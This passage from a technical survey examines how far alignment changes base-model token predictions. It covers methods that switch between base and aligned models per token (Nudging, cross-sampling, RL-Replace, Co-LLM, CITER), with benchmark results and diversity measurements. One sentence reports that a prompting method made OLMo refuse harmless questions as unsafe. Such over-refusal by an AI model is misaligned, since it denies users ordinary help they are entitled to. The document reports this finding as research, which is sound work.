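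This does not refute the hypothesis, because continued pretraining is not alignment. But it does mean that we can't conclude that only style changes just because few tokens change. The remaining evidence for the hypothesis is which tokens shift, and that evidence is stronger for chat models than for reasoning models. Even in chat models, some of the tokens that Lin and colleagues class as stylistic have large effects on the rest of the response. "Cannot" may begin a refusal, and "Here" often leads to a list. Experiments that swap tokens between base and reinforcement-trained models have also found that a few tokens can determine whether an answer is correct.

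### When agreement hides a loss of variety

An aligned model can have the same most likely token as its base model and still be far less diverse. Suppose the base model gives four possible continuations probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, while the aligned model gives the first one 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The ranking method counts this position as unshifted because the same token ranks first in both models. But the aligned model has concentrated probability on that token, a change called sharpening, which reduces the effective number of choices from 3.6 to 1.2. Ten samples would contain 3.5 different continuations on average from the base model and only 1.3 from the aligned model.

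The opposite error is also possible, because a position can count as shifted even when the aligned model is just as varied as the base model. The table compares four invented cases, listing the continuations in the same order for both models.

| Base probabilities | Aligned probabilities | Ranking method | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Effective choices, base to aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | Unshifted | 0.22 | 3.6 to 1.2 |
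| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.99, 0.01 | Unshifted | 0.08 | 1.8 to 1.1 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25, 0.24 | 0.24, 0.25, 0.25, 0.26 | Shifted | Below 0.001 | 4.0 to 4.0 |
| 0.94, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.94 | Shifted | 0.60 | 1.3 to 1.3 |

Divergence does better than rank in the first and third cases, but it does not measure lost variety. It is largest in the fourth case, where the aligned model has replaced one near-certain word with another and no variety is lost. In the second case, most of the variety is lost, yet divergence is below 0.1, the threshold for high divergence in *Sparse but Critical*.

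The main measurements in that paper also miss differences among less likely tokens, because they used nucleus sampling with a cut-off of 0.7 and calculated divergence after removing every token outside the nucleus. In the second case, both models would keep only the first token, so the divergence would be zero. That is reasonable for comparing the models under those sampling settings, where neither would choose the second token, but someone who wants varied answers would usually sample more widely. The paper reports that the changes remain sparse with other cut-offs and with estimates of the full distributions, so truncation does not explain the whole result. Many small reductions in variety could still go unnoticed among the positions with low divergence.

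Lin and colleagues' ranking method misses large changes in practice. At about 30% of the high-divergence positions in *Sparse but Critical*, the base and trained models had the same top token, so the method would count these positions as unshifted. At some of them, the distribution may have become flatter rather than sharper. The trained model had higher entropy at high-divergence positions under DAPO's looser setting than under the stricter one.

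The evidence of sharpening is clearer for supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had substantially lower entropy at the positions where it diverged from the base model. Switching schemes would need this difference to restore variety by handing uncertain words to the base model. However, the measurement comes from competition mathematics, where having several possible answers is of little use, and it does not separate variety in meaning from variety in phrasing.

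The 77.7% figure does not show where variety disappears, since it is equally consistent with a loss at a few content words and with a slight narrowing at almost every word of the answer. Finding out would require measuring the entropy of both models at each position and testing whether the alternatives lead to different ideas.

### Whose text the models share

All these comparisons use text that the aligned model wrote, which makes agreement more likely. Lin and colleagues observe that a base model can answer fluently once it has a prefix such as "Thank you for asking! The". Without such a prefix, it may not answer the question at all. The high agreement therefore describes how the base model continues a response that the aligned model has already started.

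Small rates of disagreement also add up quickly when a model writes alone. At 77.7% agreement, about 45 tokens in a 200-token answer would differ from the base model's first choice. If the disagreements were evenly spread, a base model decoding greedily would match only three or four tokens on average before diverging. It would probably diverge sooner, because disagreement is concentrated at the start. After that, it would be writing a different text, which the comparison doesn't measure.

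Comparing the models on the aligned model's text leaves out the answers it no longer gives, which matter most for diversity. Suppose an aligned model always recommends Yellowstone, then mentions geysers, bison and the best month to visit. The base model agrees with nearly all of these words because they follow from the destination, and its own answers about Maine or Chicago never enter the comparison. The count of agreeing positions would be high even though the choice of destination had removed most of the variety. A single handoff to the base model might then recover the lost answers, but the count would also be high if the base model would have chosen Yellowstone too.

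The choice of text can also affect the link with uncertainty. *Sparse but Critical* notes that fine-tuned answers may be unfamiliar to the base model. This would raise the base model's entropy on those answers and could partly explain why changes after supervised fine-tuning seem to cluster at uncertain positions.

Switching between models produces text that neither would have written alone, so rates measured on aligned text may not apply to it. The rate at which the base model is uncertain does carry over. Fei and colleagues report that Nudging, whose output comes mostly from the base model, takes around 10% of its tokens from the aligned model, close to the 11% of positions flagged in their analysis of aligned text. This doesn't show whether different words at those positions would lead to different ideas. Testing that requires generating the alternatives and reading how the text continues.

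## Benchmark tests of Nudging, where the aligned model fills in uncertain words

Developers usually train a separate aligned version of every base model, which takes a lot of compute for the largest ones. Reinforcement learning alone took 11,776 GPU hours for Tulu 3 405B, an open model. Fei and colleagues designed Nudging to avoid this training. A large base model writes most of the answer, and a much smaller aligned model supplies a word wherever the base model is uncertain. They wanted to improve answers rather than make them more varied, so their benchmarks test whether a few words from the small model can replace alignment training for the large one.

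### The algorithm

Nudging requires no training. Its main setting is the threshold γ, and it builds an answer in rounds:

1. The base model reads the question and the answer so far, and proposes the next tokens.
2. The software finds the first position where the base model's top-1 probability is below γ and keeps only the proposed tokens before it.
3. The aligned model reads the question in its own chat format, together with the answer so far, and writes up to 16 tokens.
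4. If the aligned model ends its answer within those tokens, the software adds all of them and stops. Otherwise it adds only the first word and discards the rest.
5. The base model continues from the extended text.

If the base model is still uncertain after the new word, the aligned model writes the next one too, so it can supply several words in a row.

A word here means everything up to the next space, including punctuation, so the aligned model contributes "Sure," with its comma. When Fei and colleagues had the aligned model contribute single tokens instead, the Llama-2 base model often completed "Sure" as "Surely", which usually led to a worse answer.

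The 16-token lookahead is there because base models often run on after an answer and invent further questions. In the published pseudocode, an answer ends only when the aligned model ends it or it reaches 512 tokens. Two extra rules deal with repetition. If the base model writes more than 16 tokens between handoffs and the answer already contains that passage, the software discards the repeat and turns to the aligned model. If the aligned model supplies the same word three rounds in a row, generation stops.

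Fei and colleagues illustrate the method with a word problem in which 39 girls and four boys try out for a basketball team and 26 of them get called back. The question is how many did not make the cut. Llama-2-70B alone answers 21 without showing any working. With Nudging, the base model's confidence is low at the start, so Llama-2-13B-chat supplies the opening words, "Sure, I'd". The base model continues with "love to help you with that" and then digresses about not being sure it understands. When its confidence drops again, the aligned model adds "So, let's", and the base model works through the problem and reaches the correct answer, 17. The aligned model's four words contain no arithmetic, but they get the base model to reason step by step, as the prompt had asked.

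### Results on eleven tasks

Fei and colleagues tested three model families on 13 datasets. Eleven have reference answers and cover mathematics, commonsense reasoning, symbolic puzzles and general knowledge. The other two are the open-ended and safety parts of just-eval-instruct, the instruction set that Lin and colleagues compiled. Fei's team used up to 1,000 questions from each dataset, gave no worked examples and decoded greedily. For mathematics, they took the last number in the response as the answer. For the other tasks with reference answers, GPT-4o compared the response with the reference.

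The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over the eleven tasks. In each family, the small aligned model supplied the words.

| Family | Large base model | Small aligned model | Large aligned model | Large base model with Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

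Nudging beat both of its component models in every family, and it beat the large aligned model in two of the three.

The improvement over the base model looks larger than it is because the base models often gave no answer. Asked how many apples a chef had used, Gemma-2-27B counted from "Step 1" to "Step 86" until it ran out of space. The scoring also took the last number in a response as the answer, so a base model that solved a problem correctly and then invented a new one could be marked wrong. This probably explains why Llama-2-70B scored 4.4% on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic problems, but 78.3% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, slightly above its aligned version. The large aligned model is therefore a better comparison.

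Much of Nudging's success against the large aligned models comes from the coin flip task, in which several people either flip a coin or leave it alone and the model has to say which way up it ends. The large aligned models tended to reply that the chance was 50%. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 38.3% and the nudged model 57.4%; for Gemma-2, the scores were 11.3% and 42.7%. Nudging has the higher Llama-2 average when this task is included, but without it the aligned model leads by 58.6% to 57.9%. For Gemma-2, excluding the task widens the aligned model's lead from about 4 points to nearly 8. Avoiding the 50% answer is a real advantage, but on most other tasks Nudging came close to the large aligned model without matching it. With OLMo, however, the nudged model did far better at arithmetic, scoring 71.1% on MultiArith against 32.8% for the aligned version.

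The most striking result is on a task that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. Alone, Gemma-2-27B scored 6.7% and the aligned 2B model 4.7%. Together they scored 86.0%, more than the 82.0% of the large aligned model, so the combination did more than pick the better of two answers. Some of the gain may be due to formatting, though. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 2.7% on the same task because it wrote the letters in capitals, and 94% once Fei and colleagues ignored case. They do not report a case-insensitive score for Gemma-2.

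Nudging also did better than averaging and proxy tuning. On up to 200 questions per task, its mean score for Llama-2 was 58.0%, compared with 48.0% for averaging and 53.2% for proxy tuning. The other two methods were at a disadvantage because they used only each model's most likely tokens instead of the full distributions.

### Changing either model

If the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, a small aligned model should be enough, and a stronger base model should help more than a stronger aligned one. Fei and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2 models on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Enlarging the base model improved performance a lot, while enlarging the aligned model improved it only a little, with the other model held fixed in each case.

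The two models can also come from different families. The table shows accuracy when different aligned models supplied words to Gemma-2-27B.

| Aligned model | Its own GSM8K score | GSM8K with Nudging | Its own MMLU score | MMLU with Nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B-Instruct | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

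Gemma-2-27B beat Llama-2-70B-chat when Llama-2-7B-chat filled in the words Gemma was uncertain about. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 48.5% on GSM8K and 57.4% on MMLU. A developer could therefore release a new base model and use an older, smaller assistant to align it.

The choice of aligned model hardly mattered on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge. On GSM8K, the combined score ranged from 43.3% to 74.6% and rose with the aligned model's own skill at mathematics. With only three models, this could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the aligned model's words sometimes contribute reasoning as well as style. The smallest of the three models did best, so an aligned model's size seems to be a poor predictor of how useful it is for Nudging.

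### Share of tokens, threshold and cost

The aligned model wrote about 10% of the final tokens on most tasks, and only about 5% for Gemma-2. On open-ended instructions, its share was higher for Llama-2 (15.7%) and OLMo (17.9%), and the researchers preferred slightly higher thresholds for some model families.

Fei and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that accuracy stayed fairly stable between 0.2 and 0.5. They recommend 0.3 or 0.4. The main results use the value that worked best for each model family, which slightly favours Nudging, but the stability suggests that this made little difference.

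How much Nudging slows generation depends heavily on the software. If each model caches its computations for the text so far, it does not have to process that text again after a handoff. With caching, Llama-2-70B plus the 7B chat model ran at 0.87 times the speed of the base model alone, taking about 15% more time per answer.

A version that calls the models through an ordinary programming interface wastes more work. The base model drafts 16 tokens at a time, and the software throws away everything from the first uncertain token onwards. If R is the aligned model's share of the final text and L is the draft length, each handoff wastes at most L tokens, so the wasted share of the base model's output is at most

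L / (1/R + L − 1)

For Llama-2 on open-ended instructions, with R = 0.157 and L = 16, the limit is 75%, and the measured waste was 73%. Repeated calls add delay because the model has to reread the whole text each time. In *Beyond Token-Level Guidance*, Gan, Li and Luo (2026) measured Nudging at 7.0 times the base model's running time in an implementation that used such calls. The 15% figure therefore applies only to a well-optimised system with a small aligned model.

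### Open-ended questions

On the open-ended part of just-eval-instruct, GPT-4o rated answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Nudged models scored about as well as large aligned models and far above base models. On the safety part, words from a safe small model made an unsafe base model's responses much safer. Fei and colleagues warn that a harmful small model could steer a large one in the same way.

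Lin and colleagues' URIAL prompt did about as well as Nudging on open-ended questions. The Llama-2 base model averaged a rating of 4.39 with the prompt and 4.24 with Nudging, and the Gemma-2 base model averaged 4.45 and 4.41. On the eleven tasks with reference answers, Nudging was ahead by at least 10 points in every model family. The prompt worked especially badly for OLMo, which refused harmless questions as unsafe. Nudging's clear advantage is therefore in tasks with one correct answer, where variety has little value.

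### Harder instructions and newer models

Fei and colleagues say it is unclear how well Nudging handles instructions that have several parts or require finding information in a long text. They give one example of failure, a request for a sentence of praise in which every word starts with the letter Y. Gemma-2-27B-it nearly managed it, with "You're yearningly youthful, yet yearningly wise." The nudged Gemma-2 wrote "You are a helpful assistant." Fei and colleagues explain that a word such as "You" from the aligned model can lead the base model to continue without following the constraint. The sentence is also the first line of the prompt, so the base model probably copied it. With OLMo, the base model was uncertain at every token, so the small aligned model wrote the whole answer, which was also incorrect.

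Nudging Llama-3-70B with Llama-3-8B-Instruct improved on the base model for most tasks, but often did worse than the 8B model alone. On GSM8K, the nudged model scored 68.5%, the 8B model 73.3%, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 82.8%. On MMLU, Nudging scored slightly higher than the 8B model, at 66.2% to 64.9%. Fei and colleagues attribute the weaker results to Meta's additional training of its Llama-3 assistants in mathematics, coding and reasoning. This training gives an aligned model abilities that its base model lacks, and they are lost when the base model writes most of the text. Since many developers now train their assistants this way, the case for Nudging is probably weaker for current models than for Llama-2.

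Later tests support this. Gan, Li and Luo (2026), in *To Intervene or Not*, ran Nudging on nine Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, using aligned models of 1 to 2 billion parameters to supply words to base models of 8 or 9 billion. On a sample of 100 GSM8K questions, the base model Llama-3.1-8B scored 11% alone, 27% to 59% with Nudging, and 87% after ordinary alignment training. Gemma-2-9B scored 32%, 54% to 67%, and 86% respectively. The scores depended heavily on which aligned model supplied the words, and some combinations did worse than the base model alone. Pairs within the Qwen family failed on all six benchmarks.

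The pairs in which the aligned model wrote more than about 20% of the tokens tended to do worse. Gan and colleagues suggest that a poor word from the aligned model makes the base model uncertain again about how to continue, which triggers more handoffs. When they stopped all handoffs after the aligned model's share reached 15%, accuracy fell for all four pairs they tested, so frequent handoffs seem to result from poor words more than they cause them.

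Their own method, BlendIn, uses a weighted average of the two models' distributions at uncertain positions instead of letting the aligned model fill them in. Its advantage over Nudging is small. The largest reported gain, 50%, was a rise from 10% to 15% on 100 safety prompts, and both methods scored 90% on the full test set with the same pair of models. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*, both from 2026, also intervene only where the base model is uncertain, but they use no aligned model. *Sparse Junction Steering* adjusts the base model's probabilities with a model that estimates how good each continuation will be, and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization* uses signals from a reward model to choose the tokens.

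None of these methods corrects mistakes that a model makes confidently. In their work on specialised models, Gan and colleagues found that Nudging reduced the share of a coding model's programs that were insecure only from 18% to 17%. They argue that a specialised model can write harmful text with high confidence, so an uncertainty rule never triggers. They also found that guidance from another model can keep an answer from ending. When Qwen3-8B guided Mathstral, a mathematics model, using BlendIn, accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 79.0% to 27.7%, and 84.8% of the wrong responses contained the correct answer but continued past it. Nudging's lookahead might handle stopping better, but they did not measure this separately.

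*MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 ways to combine language models, sampling answers instead of decoding greedily. With aligned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, Nudging scored 0.625 on average, while the best single model scored 0.582. With three models fine-tuned on different data, the scores were 0.550 and 0.549. The uncertainty rule can thus help when the models have different strengths, but neither test included a base model.

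### One answer per prompt

Fei and colleagues used greedy decoding, so each prompt produced one answer, and they did not measure diversity. Wang and colleagues later measured the diversity of Nudging's outputs when they compared Nudging with BACo.

In Fei and colleagues' examples, the aligned model mostly adds words such as "Great" and "Here" or list numbers, but the uncertainty rule also lets it choose some of the content. Even where the base model chooses the words, an aligned opening may already have narrowed its options. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested this by running Nudging on Llama-3-70B.

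The threshold γ could affect variety much more than accuracy. In the invented travel question with four destinations, the base model's top choice, Yellowstone, had a probability of 0.40. With γ = 0.3, the base model would choose the destination, and ten sampled answers would contain 3.6 different places on average. With γ = 0.5, the aligned model would choose it, and the average would fall to 1.3. Fei and colleagues found that accuracy was stable across a range that includes both settings, so a benchmark that scores one answer per question could give both the same score.

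## Swapping tokens between a base model and its reinforcement-trained version

Nudging usually pairs models that differ in size as well as training, so its benchmark scores reflect both differences. *Sparse but Critical* isolated the effect of training by swapping tokens between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning, and counting how many swaps it took to gain or lose the trained model's accuracy.

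The training method was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes the tokens of correct answers more likely and those of incorrect answers less likely.

### A trigger based on disagreement

The switch fires where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, P and Q, exceeds a threshold ε. This measure averages the two distributions into a third, M = (P + Q)/2, and then averages their KL divergences from M:

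JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and peaks at ln 2 when they have no token in common. If one model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.10.

Unlike an uncertainty trigger, a trigger that compares the two models' predictions must run both models at every token. It fires where each model assigns high probability to a different word, but not where both are uncertain in the same way.

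### Swaps in both directions

In forward cross-sampling, the base model writes by default, and the trained model supplies the next token wherever the two models diverge. Reverse cross-sampling swaps the roles. After a set number of handoffs, the default model finishes the answer alone, so the researchers could measure how accuracy changed as they allowed more handoffs.

They used Qwen2.5-32B with its SimpleRL and DAPO versions, and sampled 32 answers to each problem in the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The token figures are averages per answer and exclude handoffs where both models drew the same token.

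| Test and training | Base model alone | Trained model alone | Trained tokens in base text | Accuracy after forward swaps | Base tokens in trained text | Accuracy after reverse swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 8.2 | 25.5 | 3.86% (38) | Over 25 | 5% (29) | Below 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 8.2 | 44.8 | 7.8% (280) | Over 44 | 10.1% (173) | Below 8.5 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 5.3 | 12.7 | 1.53% (13) | Over 14 | 4.73% (31) | Below 4 |
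| AIME 2025, DAPO | 5 | 32 | 6.47% (230) | Over 33 | 9.89% (181) | Below 4.5 |

On AIME 2024, inserting 38 tokens per answer from the SimpleRL model tripled the base model's accuracy, and inserting 29 base tokens into the SimpleRL model's answers was enough to undo the gain from training. Swaps were triggered more often than these counts suggest. In the first test, the SimpleRL model wrote 75 tokens per answer, but about half of them matched the tokens the base model had drawn. Accuracy rose and collapsed in the same way with Mistral-Small-24B.

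On AIME 2025, the base model with SimpleRL tokens scored slightly higher than the SimpleRL model. This may be chance, because each competition has only 30 problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, evaluated another trained model on AIME 2025 six times and got scores from 20.4% to 23.3%.

Full recovery is partly built into the method, since a text in which the trained model supplies the token at every divergent position will resemble that model's own. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case by using greedy decoding and replacing the base model's token wherever the two models' top tokens differed. This matched the trained model's accuracy exactly on all four pairs tested, which was guaranteed because the procedure produces the same text as the trained model does under greedy decoding. The informative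 result is that only 1% to 4% of positions had to be changed.

In *Sparse but Critical*, accuracy rose steadily as the trained model supplied more tokens, and fell just as steadily when the base model's tokens replaced the trained model's. The first few swaps already had a measurable effect, even though the default model wrote everything after them. The benefit of training therefore seems to be spread over dozens or hundreds of token choices.

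Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, found less even gains as a helper model supplied more of the tokens. They used Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, to replace individual tokens from a 0.6-billion-parameter base model. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from about 41% to 61% as the helper's share of tokens grew from 0.5% to 3%, then levelled off near 80% when the helper supplied 13%. The helper was more than ten times larger than the base model, so some of this gain probably comes from its size rather than its training.

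In both studies, accuracy depended on which token positions were chosen. When the Qwen researchers placed DAPO tokens at random positions, accuracy improved only slowly. Shen and colleagues reached an average accuracy of 29.1% when the helper wrote about 4% of tokens, at points of disagreement. Accuracy was 26.4% when the helper wrote a random 25% of tokens, and 25.7% when it wrote the first part of the answer, up to 25% of tokens.

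### Ordinary words with large effects

In *Sparse but Critical*, swapping tokens changed how often the answer was correct, even though most of the swapped tokens were plausible in context and many would look interchangeable to a reader. Each token becomes part of the text that both models continue from, so a synonym can alter every later prediction.

That experiment swapped many kinds of token together, so it cannot show that any particular synonym matters. Zhang and colleagues isolated one stylistic word. They tested Qwen3-4B-Base and a GRPO-trained version of it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Their decoder, RL-Replace, uses the trained model's most likely token wherever the two models' top tokens differ (about 4% of positions) and samples from the base model everywhere else. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%.

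Every RL-Replace answer began with "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no further help, raised accuracy to 13.2%, an increase of about a third of the gain from training. The word has no mathematical content, but in 43% of answers it replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was continuing the chat template instead of starting a solution. Part of the effect may therefore be that "Alright" prompts the model to start answering. Also using the trained model's tokens later in the answer added 5.2 points.

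Most of those later swaps also look minor. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct RL-Replace answers to problems that the base model failed in all 16 attempts. Ordinary wording changes, such as "perhaps" to "maybe", made up 74.7% of the 9,099 replacements that altered the text. The researchers did not test these changes individually, and many may have had no effect.

Other swaps clearly changed the course of the answer. One problem asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation with two families of solutions. One RL-Replace answer initially gave 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's most likely next token would have started a new section heading, but the trained model supplied "Wait" instead. A check for overlap followed, written mostly by the base model. It showed that one pair belonged to both families, which gave the correct answer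 of 117.

The effect of "Wait" depends on where it appears. When the researchers inserted it by a fixed rule, after a formula and before a new heading, accuracy fell to 4.5%. A list of useful words would therefore be a poor substitute for the trained model's choices.

These results suggest that shifted tokens affect more than style. Replacing them changed the accuracy of the answers, which should have stayed roughly the same if the tokens affected only tone and format. Even a conventional opening word affected the mathematics that followed. A router that assigns "style words" to one model and "content words" to the other may therefore let both models affect the content.

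The broader form of the superficial alignment hypothesis fits the evidence better. In the forward tests, the base model wrote about 88% to 97% of the tokens and carried out most of the reasoning once the trained model had redirected it. The earlier comparison of distributions also found that over 80% of the trained models' top tokens at divergent positions were in the base model's top three. The two models' lists of leading candidates overlapped much more once they included the second-ranked token. Akgül and colleagues similarly found that where the top tokens differed, the trained model's choice ranked between 2.1 and 2.4 on average in the base model.

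When the base model takes over at these positions, it therefore often samples from a short list of tokens that includes the trained model's preferred one. The other tokens are more likely to lead to a wrong answer on a mathematics problem, but they could be equally good on an open-ended question.

### Whether uncertainty finds the same positions

Several experiments have tested whether the base model's uncertainty can replace the disagreement trigger. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), by the same Qwen team, compared triggers for forward swaps on AIME 2024, including base-model entropy and divergence. With a suitable threshold, each trigger could match the trained model's accuracy by replacing 5% to 30% of tokens. Entropy needed the most replacements.

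The most efficient trigger replaced a token drawn by the base model if the trained model gave it a much lower probability than the base model did. It replaced about 10% of tokens. Unlike the divergence trigger, it kept any token that the trained model also favoured.

Akgül and colleagues had more success with entropy under greedy decoding. They used the trained model's token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2, or at 1.2% to 8.3% of positions. This matched the trained model on one of four model pairs, came close on another, and improved on the base model on the other two. Zhang and colleagues defined high-divergence positions as the 10% with the largest KL divergence. The base model's entropy was higher at such a position than at an ordinary one about 95% of the time.

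In a further test, Zhang and colleagues kept the "Alright" opening and used the base model's top token wherever the two models disagreed. Accuracy was 14.7%, compared with 18.4% when the trained model chose those tokens. Most of the benefit of the later handoffs therefore came from the trained model's choices rather than from removing randomness at those positions.

This is a good sign for Nudging's rule, which gives uncertain positions to the aligned model, but it suggests the opposite rule is risky. If the base model tends to be uncertain where the two models diverge most, a router that gives it those positions will let it make many of the choices that were essential in the reverse cross-sampling experiments. In those experiments, replacing about 5% of SimpleRL's tokens with the base model's removed all of SimpleRL's advantage. A router meant to increase diversity could easily replace more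 than 5%, although its uncertainty threshold would not select exactly the same positions.

### Variety after token swaps

The cross-sampling experiments in *Sparse but Critical* tested causally how changing which model supplies certain tokens affects the accuracy of whole answers in mathematics. They did not measure how much the answers differed from one another. The trained models also had no preference training, so the counts of 38 or 280 tokens may not carry over to a chat assistant.

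Zhang and colleagues measured variety by counting the distinct openings (the first 300 characters) and distinct final answers among 16 answers to each of the 120 problems. They also drew at least 256 answers per problem to estimate how many problems each method would solve at least once in 256 attempts.

| Method | Accuracy per attempt | Distinct openings in 16 | Distinct final answers in 16 | Problems solved in 256 attempts |
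|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 15.6 | 9.42 | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 3.2 | 7.98 | 61.4% |
| RL-Replace | 18.4% | 9.7 | 8.82 | 67.5% |

RL-Replace recovered a little over half of the variety that training had removed, by both counts, while keeping about 90% of the gain in accuracy. Neither count measures useful ideas well. Two openings may differ only in wording, and because each problem has one correct answer, nearly all the variety in final answers consists of different mistakes.

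The last column is better evidence, since extra attempts help only if some of them reach the right answer. RL-Replace led the trained model by 6.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It led the base model by a similar margin, but that interval just included zero. The researchers also tried choosing a model at random for each whole answer, using the trained model 92% of the time to match RL-Replace's accuracy. This solved only 61.5% of problems in 256 attempts, fewer than RL-Replace, which mixes the models within each answer but requires running both at every token.

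RL-Replace always takes the trained model's top token when the two models' top tokens differ, so those positions add no randomness. All of its variety comes from positions where the models share a top token, which Lin and colleagues' ranking method would count as unshifted. The result suggests that training narrowed the distribution at some of these positions too, and that the base model can restore part of the lost variety there with little loss of accuracy.

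RL-Replace still starts every answer with the same word, which may limit its variety. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the choice of first token affects how much answers vary in meaning, even when the comparison excludes that token.

For mathematics, it is safer to use the base model where both models rank the same token first and the trained model where they differ. Open-ended questions may need a different division, because the base model can give a different answer without being wrong, such as Maine instead of Yellowstone.

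## Trained routers that choose which model writes each token

Nudging, BACo and the token-swapping experiments use switching rules that researchers set by hand. A router can instead learn from examples which model should write each token. No dataset records which model should have written a given token, so this has to be inferred during training, and the published methods differ mainly in how they do it. Most of them pair a small model with a larger or more specialised one to save computation or combine skills, rather than to restore variety.

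### Co-LLM and the hidden choice

Shen, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Decode Collaboratively with Multiple Language Models*, introduced Co-LLM, an early trained router that later researchers use as a baseline. A small model writes by default and can defer to an assistant model, which is usually larger. A hidden variable Z_t is 0 if the small model writes token t and 1 if the assistant does. The probability of deferring depends on the text so far but not on which model wrote it. The joint likelihood of a text X and a sequence of choices Z is therefore

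P(X, Z) = ∏ P_θ(Z_t | X_<t) × P_{Z_t}(X_t | X_<t)

where θ stands for the router's parameters, and P_0 and P_1 are the small model and the assistant. A training text contains the tokens but not the choices, so the training objective adds up both possibilities at each token:

P(X_t | X_<t) = P_θ(Z_t = 0 | X_<t) × P_0(X_t | X_<t) + P_θ(Z_t = 1 | X_<t) × P_1(X_t | X_<t)

The product of these terms is the marginal likelihood of the text, and training maximises its logarithm.

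Suppose a training answer reads "This summer, go to Maine". At the last word, the small model gives Maine a probability of 0.1, the assistant gives it 0.6, and the router defers to the assistant with probability 0.2. The marginal likelihood of the word is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. The assistant contributes 0.12 of this, or 60%, which is more than the current 20% deferral probability, so the gradient raises the probability of deferring. If that probability rose to 0.6, the likelihood of the word would be 0.40. The small model also learns from this word, but its gradient is only 40% of the usual size, matching its share of the likelihood. Training therefore does less to teach the small model words that the assistant already predicts well.

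The router is a single layer of weights applied to the small model's last hidden state, the vector from which that model predicts the next token. Training updates the router and the small model together, but not the assistant. Training requires only the assistant's probability for the actual next token, so the assistant can run on someone else's server.

The router first learns to predict weak labels, which are 1 where the assistant's top token matches the training text and the small model's does not, and 0 elsewhere. Likelihood training then revises the router's choices. When the researchers kept the labels fixed instead, accuracy on GSM8K was 40.0% rather than 45.0%.

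During generation, the assistant writes a token if the deferral probability exceeds a threshold η. Lowering η makes the small model defer more often. The researchers picked η for each task using a small validation set.

The table shows results for Llama models with 7 and 70 billion parameters. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older OpenAI model. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions.

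| System | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | MATH | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, fine-tuned | 69.3 | 34.5 | 7.6 | 33.0 |
| 70B, not fine-tuned | 11.6 | 13.5 | 2.1 | 30.8 |
| Random choice between the two | 46.3 | 17.0 | 6.1 | 14.3 |
| Co-LLM | 71.9 | 45.0 | 15.1 | 36.5 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 78.6 | 52.5 | 11.7 | 35.5 |

Co-LLM beat both of its component models on every task. The 70B assistant was a base model, and for AlpacaEval the 7B model was instruction-tuned. Co-LLM therefore used the same kind of pair as Nudging, but with a trained router instead of an uncertainty rule. In one example, the 7B model wrote the outline of a list and the 70B model filled in the items. This is close to the division needed in the travel example, where the aligned model handles the style and the base model handles the content.

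The best share of assistant tokens varied by task, and accuracy fell if the small model deferred to the assistant too much or too little. In one algebra problem, the small model alone got the wrong answer and the assistant alone produced nothing useful, but together they got the right answer when the assistant wrote 40% of the tokens. An assistant without alignment training can also ruin an answer. In a recipe for a Georgian dish, one bad token made the ingredient list keep adding another cup of chopped herbs.

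### CITER and the consequences of a choice

Co-LLM evaluates a choice of model by how well each model predicts the next word of a reference answer. But a token that differs from the reference can still lead to a correct answer. *CITER* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a router to account for what happens later in the text.

They treat routing as a reinforcement learning problem. Q_S is the expected reward for the rest of the answer if the small model writes the next token, and Q_L is the same for the large model. The probability that the small model is the better choice is σ(β(Q_S − Q_L)), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and β sets how sharply the preference responds to the difference. Under simplifying assumptions, this equals the router's own probability of choosing the small model. Training then becomes ordinary classification, with a label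 at each position for the model that should write. The labels come from three cases:

1. If the small model's next token matches the reference answer, the label is "small".
2. If only the large model's token matches, the label is "large".
3. If neither matches, the small model writes its token and the two models finish the answer together under the current router. The label is "small" if the final answer is correct and "large" if it is wrong.

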